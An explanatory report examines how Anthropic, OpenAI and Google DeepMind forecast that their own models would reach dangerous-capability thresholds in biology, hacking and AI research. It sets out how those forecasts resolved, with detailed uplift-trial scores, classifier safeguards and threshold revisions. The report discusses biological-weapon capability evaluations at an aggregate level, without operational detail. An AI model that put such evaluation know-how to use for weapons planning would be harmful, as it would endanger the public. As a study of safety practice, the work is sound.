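# AI developers' forecasts that their own models would soon reach safety thresholds, and how those forecasts turned out

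## What are safety thresholds, and how do developers say one is near?

In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic wrote in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model of that name, that there was a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", which were stricter than the protections on any of its models at the time. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

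A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's safety tests and the decision to release it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's February statement was a self-forecast, which is a developer's published statement that one of its future models will or may reach such a threshold. The May decision was the forecast's resolution, the later published decision that shows whether the forecast came true.

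Developers write these rules themselves, in documents usually called safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists 12 companies that have one. The three main frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three cover much the same dangers: biological and similar weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

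### From threshold to safeguards

To set a threshold, a developer's staff work out how a model could contribute to a harm, such as an attack with a pathogen, and then what the model would have to be able to do to contribute in that way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

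Developers then test the model. They can't test most thresholds directly, because they won't have a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps. Instead they use stand-ins: questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure, exercises in ordering precursor materials, and trials that measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it. They also try to measure the most the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of a framework first published in 2023 and known as the RSP, required tests on versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or get around its refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, slower work can follow,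 such as probing by outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The results go into a report, and people inside the company decide what they mean. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had one team write the report and a second team criticise it over several rounds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Both companies also consult outside experts.

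If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it applies two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. For Claude Opus 4, the main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the other protections.

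When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, a finding known as a rule-out, or else "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote added that models might remain in this position for a "substantial period", neither shown to be close to the threshold nor cleared. Applying a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model reached it is called precautionary activation, and Claude Opus 4 received the stricter protections this way. OpenAI left more to judgment. Its advisory group weighs all the evidence and may decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research.

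### The three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards, and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are levels of capability, as are Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google also sets an early warning threshold, now called an "alert threshold", a little below each CCL to signal that a later model might reach the CCL. The table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as they stood when the two companies began to publish forecasts, and Google's from the April 2026 version. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

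| | Anthropic (October 2024) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | ASL-2 for all models at the time; ASL-3 above a threshold; ASL-4 still to come | High and Critical | CCLs, each with an early warning threshold below it |
| Biological and similar weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining CBRN weapons and deploying them | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without people | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
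| Hacking | No threshold, only a commitment to keep assessing | High: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: working zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems without people, or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal alone | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
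| AI research | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration of progress | High: the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Acceleration: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: doing the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
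| Consequence | ASL-3 security, and for CBRN also ASL-3 limits on use | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A response plan, safeguards, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The thresholds in the biology row are similar in substance. Anthropic's CBRN threshold and OpenAI's High both concern help to a person with basic training who could not otherwise manage the task. Google's depends on the amount of added harm, which is harder to check against a test score. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, the threshold does not rise as chatbots in general improve, and each new generation of models comes nearer to it.

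A forecast that a model will need certain safeguards can come true more easily than a forecast that it will have certain capabilities. Anthropic wrote that its next model might *require ASL-3 safeguards*, but under its own rule a model could require them simply because its test results were no longer clear. A forecast that a model will reach High is, on its face, a claim about what the model can do.

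Developers also change their thresholds. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions of Google's framework in 23 months. The latest added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, from Low to Critical, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut them to two. OpenAI also lowered the bar for one route to Critical in hacking, from the ability to attack "all software projects" in 2023 to "many hardened real-world critical systems" in 2025. Anthropic has made the biggest change. Since version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, it has used ASLs only for protections it already has in place. Anyone judging a forecast has to check which wording applied when the developer made it and which applied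 when the developer announced the result.

### Why the frameworks look ahead

Safeguards take months to build. To protect Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to train its classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, fix what they found, limit how fast data could leave its systems, and require two people to authorise sensitive access. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security alone would require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. A company that starts this work only after a test shows that its model has reached a threshold cannot sell the finished model until the safeguards are ready.

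Anthropic's policy also set out what would happen if the required safeguards were late. The company could use interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if they gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would have to withdraw the model or even delete its weights, and it could not train a more capable model until the required security was in place. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done as of April 2025. Developers therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to anticipate when a model will reach a threshold.

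Developers test their models at intervals. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full round of tests when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. With a longer interval, a model can improve a lot between rounds, through further training or because users find better ways to prompt it. Anthropic noted in 2025 that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine where they stand relative to it.

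In each full round of testing, the 2024 policy required staff to make "informal forecasts" of how much test results would improve before the next one. According to a footnote, staff had to estimate how far widely available techniques for drawing out a model's abilities would advance, and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round began. Anthropic called both of these open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until they "can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they could not yet be. The forecasts replaced a sixfold buffer in the original policy. According to the change log in the 2026 version, Anthropic removed the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how wide the gap between a model and a threshold should be.

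In December 2023, OpenAI had made a broader promise that it would be "forecasting the future development of risks" to gain lead time on safety and security measures. Under its 2025 framework, work on safeguards begins when a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", before any formal finding. Models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" need extra safeguards while still in development.

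*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version of Google's framework. It described "early warning evaluations", which Google would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level (CCL). It also pointed to a Google paper in which expert forecasters predicted future capabilities. In the current version, the early warning threshold flags that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google can base the threshold on expert opinion as well as on test scores. When a model crosses it, Google follows a response plan for that model's successors, though the plan may consist of raising the threshold if Google judges that the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) added that, in any case, it applies some protections before a model reaches a CCL.

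None of these clauses requires a developer to publish its forecast. Anthropic's clause concerned test scores, and the company could have complied with it in February 2025 by writing an internal memo. Companies chose to publish the self-forecasts that are public, and outsiders don't know how many others they kept private.

### Four kinds of statement

Developers talk about approaching thresholds in several ways, and it is easy to count as predictions statements that predict nothing.

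Some forecasts state a probability about the next model, and Anthropic's sentence about ASL-3 is the clearest example. It specifies the level and the model, so a reader can later check what happened. It also hedges twice, with "substantial probability" and "may", and gives no number. If Claude Opus 4 had come out under ASL-2, Anthropic could fairly have replied that it never said the upgrade was certain. Such forecasts can be shown wrong only as a series, if the outcomes keep going the other way.

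In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was on the cusp of systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". It did not hedge with "may", but it also gave no date and named no model or category of danger. The forecast was therefore less likely to fail than its confident wording suggests, because a High finding in biology, hacking or AI research would count as a success and only a long period without one would count as a failure.

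Some developers make a **planning assumption** that a model may reach a threshold. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, whether or not it had established by then that the model needed them. In December 2025, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach its High threshold for hacking. A company can sensibly prepare for something it thinks has a one in ten chance of happening, so such a plan reveals little about what the company expects and cannot turn out false. Once a company has decided to apply safeguards whatever the tests show, their presence on the next model is no longer evidence that the model reached the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, that evidence has to come from the test results Anthropic reported alongside the safeguards.

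**"Cannot rule out."** On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI was judging an existing model that it had spent the previous days testing. It meant that the evidence no longer supported a finding that Astra was below the Critical threshold. The statement looked like a forecast to the public because nobody outside OpenAI could use Astra. More testing might show that Astra had reached the threshold or that it fell short, and either result would help show how accurately OpenAI measures its models, rather than how well it predicts future ones.

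Only the stated probability and the undated expectation are clearly forecasts. Developers usually say "cannot rule out" later, in the announcement that resolves an earlier forecast. Anthropic used almost the same words about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its February forecast came due.

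## How did Anthropic's forecasts about biological weapons turn out?

In February 2025, Anthropic forecast that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards. The forecast came true about 87 days later if the "next model" was Claude Opus 4, but the company released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day. Anthropic has since warned that it may soon be unable to rule out that its models have reached a higher threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programs and other groups with money and expertise. In October 2026, it judged that its leading models were still below that threshold.

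Anthropic called the lower threshold CBRN-3 and the higher one CBRN-4. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but Anthropic's own tests were almost entirely about biology. For chemical weapons it drew on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and it does not publish those results.

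### What Anthropic saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic made the forecast immediately after concluding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it was about to release, was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds to ship under ASL-2. It based the forecast on its recent tests of weapons-related capabilities, so a model that needed ASL-3 for some other reason, such as its skill at AI research, would not have made the forecast correct.

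For this release Anthropic tested the model repeatedly during training, which it had not done before. It examined six snapshots: an early one with little fine-tuning, two without training to refuse harmful requests, two release candidates and the final model. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so the company's leaders saw the highest score any snapshot reached. Because the first results were hard to interpret, the two review teams went through several rounds of criticism instead of the usual one.

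Two human trials came closest to testing CBRN-3 directly. Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Control groups could use only the internet, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from the outside company Sepal. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

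Sepal's participants scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees scored 27% and 57%. The model multiplied the average score by about 2.1 in both groups. One employee scored 91%, but nobody produced a convincing plan without a mistake that would have made it fail.

Before the trials, Anthropic had decided that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capability. It had also set limits for uplift, the ratio of the score with the model to the control score. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the added risk acceptable, and 5 or more would make it significant. Anthropic had derived these limits for a real-world trial, in which people would also have to obtain materials and handle equipment, and applied them to a paper exercise to be cautious. An uplift of 5 was impossible in this exercise, since five times a control score of 24% is 120%. An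 uplift of 2.8 required a score of about 67% for Sepal's participants and 76% for Anthropic's employees, and the two groups fell 17 and 19 points short.

The other tests gave mixed results. In one, the model had to complete a 13-part task in acquiring a pathogen, from designing the work to writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as clearing the model and one above 80% as a sign of ASL-3 capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, which was inconclusive. It beat experts with doctorates on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored above the human baseline on a virology test, but so had its predecessor. Anthropic also stopped using a public set of questions on laboratory skills to clear models, because its models now scored too well on it.

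Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the most recent version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the uplift trials, the virology test and the weapons questions, so an outsider extrapolating from these scores might not have predicted that a model would soon reach the threshold. But Anthropic saw that the newer model gave better advice at key steps, made fewer critical mistakes and could keep working with a user on a long task. Some outside experts also noticed that its knowledge of some steps toward making a weapon had improved. The company was also running out of tests that could clear a model, and any model it could not clear would require ASL-3.

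Unlike its readers, Anthropic knew its plans for the next model, but it had not finished that model when it made its forecast in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives March 2025 as the date of the web data used in training. The forecast was therefore a real prediction, though the company may have had early versions to look at.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

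In May Anthropic put both new models through most of the same tests. The control group in the new uplift trial scored 25%.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, average score with the model | 80% indicates ASL-3 capability (set in February) | 50% and 57% | 63% | 42% |
| Same trial, uplift | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.1 in February; 1.53 under the later rubric | 2.53 | 1.70 |
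| Long pathogen tasks | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% indicates ASL-3 capability | 69.7% (one task) | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Deloitte's specialists, after three days of questioning | Their judgment | Critical errors that would have prevented success | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

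The rise in uplift from 2.1 to 2.53 understates the improvement, because Deloitte revised its rubric between the two rounds. Under the new rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53, so uplift rose from 1.53 to 2.53 in three months. The revision also weakens the original case for the forecast, because under the new rubric Claude 3.7 Sonnet had helped people much less than Anthropic believed in February.

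In May, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was too close to its published limit of 2.8 for the trial to count in favor of clearing the model. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and each group had only eight to ten people, so a couple of better plans could have closed the gap. In February, Anthropic had accepted an uplift of 2.1 as evidence that a model was far from the threshold, but in May it did not say how far below the limit a result must be to count as reassuring.

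The pathogen tasks gave a stronger signal. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one of them, above the level Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability. Several outside testers also told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. But the model did no better on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. Every participant in the uplift trial still made critical mistakes, and Deloitte's specialists saw errors that would have stopped many attackers.

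Anthropic had concentrated on tests that can show a model is below a threshold. Tests that can show a model is above one are harder to run and usually involve human trials. In May, Anthropic therefore concluded only that it could not show Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, which was enough for a forecast about required safeguards to come true. It was still evaluating whether the model needed the protections, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2.

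### Which model was the "next model"?

Claude Sonnet 4 was also Anthropic's next model, and it did not need ASL-3. Its scores on the pathogen tasks, 55% and 63.5%, were too high to clear it on that test alone. Anthropic cleared it by giving more weight to the uplift trial and to Deloitte's specialists, who found that Claude Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Claude Opus 4. The trial had used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

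The forecast came true with Claude Opus 4 if "our next model" meant Anthropic's next most capable model. However, Anthropic made the forecast when describing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and if the phrase meant that model's successor in the same product line, the forecast was wrong because the predicted upgrade did not happen.

The first reading seems better because a developer can always release a smaller model that falls below a threshold, so a forecast about its next release would reveal little about progress. Anthropic did this later, when it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also planned to protect its next top model in any case, and it described that model as "our next, most advanced model", which supports the first reading. But it published that phrase only in May, when it already knew how both models had done.

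A reader in February had less information and could reasonably have expected the forecast to apply to the next Sonnet, because the card described a Sonnet model and compared it mainly with an earlier Sonnet. The loose wording also made the forecast more likely to succeed, because Anthropic later released two models together and could point to either one. The forecast would have clearly failed only if Anthropic had concluded that neither model had reached the threshold.

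If the forecast referred to the next Sonnet model, it was one generation early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the Sonnet after that, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as having ASL-3 protections.

### CBRN-3 after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic did not go back to ASL-2 for its top models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, no longer described ASL-3 as a precaution and said the protections were applied "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". The model scored 84.5% and 91.2% on the two pathogen tasks, both now above the 80% line. Anthropic no longer listed the human trial of weapons planning among its tests for ASL-3.

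Anthropic explained in February 2026 that, since Claude Opus 4, it had required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judged by comparing scores on automated tests. It saved the expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. A decision that Anthropic had called provisional in May 2025 thus became the standard for later models. Anthropic also used the uplift figure from Claude Opus 4 to describe Claude Opus 4.6.

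This saves money, and it is cautious, because a stronger model gets at least the protections of a weaker one. As a result, though, Anthropic stopped running the kind of trial most likely to show whether its best models had crossed CBRN-3. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that it was highly uncertain. It did not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous work. Nine months after Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had still not established that the model needed its safeguards.

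The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed under ASL-2, although it scored 76% on one of the pathogen tasks, just under the 80% line. By October 2026, Anthropic was treating another small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as meeting this threshold, which it now calls CB-1. Anthropic (2026) reported the decision, which it based on automated tests alone, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its models' safety tests. By its own assessment, its cheapest line of models had reached this level of capability about 17 months after the same level led it to protect its largest model in May 2025.

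### CBRN-4: harder to rule out each time

A model would reach the CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or greatly lowering the technical barriers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described this as raising a second-tier state program to the level of a first-tier one.

Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4, concluding that the model was "still far" from the threshold. The model did only slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, and it fell clearly below the bar on four of six tasks in computational biology. An expert who spent two days discussing weapons design with it found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

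Two generations later, most of that evidence was gone. The table compares the three models on the tests that Anthropic repeated, using figures from each model's own card where the card gives them. The last column comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
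| Creative biology questions (biology PhDs scored 14%) | 45% | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| Six computational biology tasks | Clearly below the bar on 4 | Above the lower bar on 3 | Above the lower bar on all 6 |
| Virus-protocol trial with experts, average score | 49.8% | 66.8% | 52% |
| Same trial, critical mistakes out of 18 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

A high score on these automated tests does not show that a model has reached CBRN-4. Anthropic explained that it means only that the test can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold. By February 2026 the automated tests were largely useless for this purpose, and the company depended on human trials and expert opinion.

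In the main human trial, people with doctoral-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18, would be an important signal. With Claude Opus 4.5, it measured an uplift of 1.97, just short of the first threshold, and the mistake count did not meet the second. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4 had reached an uplift of 1.82 in a comparable trial, which is closer to the threshold of 2 than Anthropic's verdict of "still far" in May would suggest.

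These ratios are sensitive to the control group's score. Participants in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the Claude Opus 4 trial had two, and the control group also did better with more time. Dividing the scores by the uplift figures gives a control score of about 34% in the longer trial and 27% in the shorter one. Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed the threshold if its control group had scored slightly lower.

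In the same card, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime", and wrote that the rule-out for Claude Opus 4.5 was already less clear than it would have liked. An expert tester had found some of the model's ideas for more dangerous pathogens credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic still described current models as "significantly far away" from CBRN-4, a phrase it had used in May. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote only that current models were "short of" that threshold.

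This forecast was as much about Anthropic's ability to measure its models as about the models themselves. The company admitted that it knew little about state weapons programs, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, and that it could not say exactly which abilities would make a difference to them. It could therefore become unable to rule out CBRN-4 even if its next model posed no new danger. Either way, a model for which Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-4 would require the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

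Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were inconclusive. Its users scored lower in the virus-protocol trial than those of Claude Opus 4.5, though they had a day less. In a new trial, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to design novel biological work. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, and Opus 4.6 gave no significant advantage over Opus 4.5. More than a dozen specialists who also tested the model found it good at summarizing research and producing many ideas quickly, but poor at telling good ideas from bad ones.

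Anthropic again ruled out CBRN-4. It repeated its warning, adding that the margin was narrowing and that it expected later models to be harder to assess. The automated tests support that expectation, but the human trials don't, because they showed no progress between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Between those two models, Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds. For Claude Opus 4.6, the virus-protocol trial would raise concern only if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes, instead of 4.5, and Anthropic's description of the threshold no longer mentioned uplift. The old threshold was very cautious, since a single critical mistake would probably ruin a protocol. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the threshold, and after consulting experts, it decided that the new one better reflected what happens when people take a protocol into a laboratory.

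The change did not affect the result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 mistakes, too many to meet even the old cutoff. It matters more for the forecast, because a later model must now reduce that average by almost three quarters before the trial counts against it. Under the old cutoff, a reduction of about a third would have been enough.

### Novel weapons and the models of late 2026

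Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy and changed the thresholds. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from this part of its analysis, because access to materials limits those threats more than knowledge does. In place of CBRN-4, Anthropic assessed whether a model could significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to make and use new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

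The new threshold also covers teams that don't belong to a state, but it is limited to help with new weapons. A model that greatly sped up a state's work on a known pathogen could have met CBRN-4 but would not meet the new threshold. If the November 2025 warning is read as a forecast about CBRN-4, there is now no exact test of whether it came true.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold and that the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from an AI would matter most. It also disclosed that it had removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, which had somewhat reduced the model's scores. Someone who stole the model might be able to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Removing training data complicates any developer's forecasts about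 its own models, because the developer can delay the outcome it predicted by keeping the relevant knowledge out of its next model.

By October 2026 Anthropic was calling the higher threshold CB-2. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September), Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had not reached it. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower threshold, CB-1, but gave it broader safeguards than Claude Opus 5 had received. These also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the narrower safeguards because Anthropic estimated that they were well below Claude Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons.

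Anthropic's warning has not come true in the most important respect. More than ten months after it wrote that a clear rule-out might soon be impossible, the company was still ruling out the higher threshold, though it had changed the threshold in the meantime. The warning has not been proved wrong either, because "soon" sets no deadline. The broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that Anthropic has become more concerned about the next level, much as it did before Claude Opus 4. The other rule-outs depend heavily on that model, because Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 largely by comparing them with stronger models that it had already judged to be below CB-2.

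## How did OpenAI's forecasts about biology turn out?

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI predicted three times that its models would reach its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, meaning that they could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. On July 17, 142 days after the first prediction, it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as a High model, applying the safeguards for that level. If that counts as reaching the threshold, the forecasts came true quickly. It is less clear that they were right about what the models could do. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help novices this much, and three weeks later it wrote that GPT-5 was only close to doing so.

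### The evidence from deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, a model trained to reason before answering. In the *Deep Research System Card* (February 25, 2025), OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected rapid progress to continue and models "to cross this threshold in the near future". OpenAI did not specify a model or a date.

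OpenAI rated deep research Medium, one level below High on the four-level scale it then used. It had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. To reach High, a model would have to give similar help to people without that expertise.

Deep research did best on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied 350 questions on fixing failed virology experiments. A version of deep research without safety training scored 62% on these, and the human average was 40%. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had written another set about know-how that people usually pick up only by doing the work. On that set, the model scored 68% or 72%, depending on whether it could browse the web. Both scores were higher than the 63% scored by a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group with PhDs, but lower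 than the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

The model did worse on 108 questions that required written answers. OpenAI took published laboratory protocols, introduced serious errors, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Deep research got at most 28% right. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Deep research did beat the expert score of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a public test of the same skill, but OpenAI considered its own questions more diverse and better verified.

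Specialists who tried the model concluded that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. No novices took part in any of these tests. OpenAI had good evidence that the model could supply much of what a trained biologist knows, and it inferred that people without training would soon be able to use that knowledge. The inference is plausible, but the tests did not show whether a beginner can follow good advice in a laboratory and notice when advice is bad, which is the hardest part of the question.

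### o3 and the June forecast

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under its revised framework. The revised High threshold covers the same thing that OpenAI had described in February, so the change of framework does not make the forecast harder to judge. (The web version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) includes a table of the revised thresholds, but the original PDF does not.)

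OpenAI found both o3 and o4-mini below High. This did not disprove the February forecast, because OpenAI had written "in the near future" rather than specifying the next model, and only two months had passed. OpenAI repeated the forecast almost word for word in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The finished o3 was also a poor test of whether the next generation would cross the threshold, because deep research already ran on an early version of o3.

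One result in April did suggest progress. A version of o3 with web access and no safety training scored 43% on the flawed protocols, just above the experts' median of 42%. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove cases where the model could have found answers online, and the corrected score was below the median again.

OpenAI made its most confident forecast on June 18, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It expected that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology", and it described the safeguards it was preparing for them. It confirmed that o3 was still below the threshold, and acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

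Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, but OpenAI gave no exact timeframe. Because he said only "some of," the forecast could still be right if several successors fell short.

ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the June 18 post. OpenAI runs its biology tests during training, and before the release it also had outside groups attack the new safeguards and ran a study with novices. It had therefore probably seen an early version of the agent by the time of the post. If so, the post was closer to advance notice of a decision than to a prediction about an unknown model. The February forecast is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI made it almost five months before the release.

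### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision was precautionary, like Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

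OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and the new one was a little better. Several recent improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over the threshold. This approach is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the last one might never find a jump large enough to act on. But it gives outsiders no way to check why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent, rather than one model earlier or later.

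The automated tests are also inconclusive. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score so far on the questions about flawed protocols, but still scored below the experts' median. No model had matched the experts' consensus on the questions about practical know-how.

Outside testers found a clearer improvement, though a narrow one. Eight people from SecureBio judged the agent to be about as capable as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. On ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had. The testers may have underestimated it on two other sets of questions, because partway through testing it began to answer after about 15 seconds instead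 of searching at length, and its scores fell below o3's.

OpenAI also had seven biosecurity and biosafety experts each spend three to five hours with a version that would not refuse their requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgment, while an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. The model also got details wrong in ways that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going anyway.

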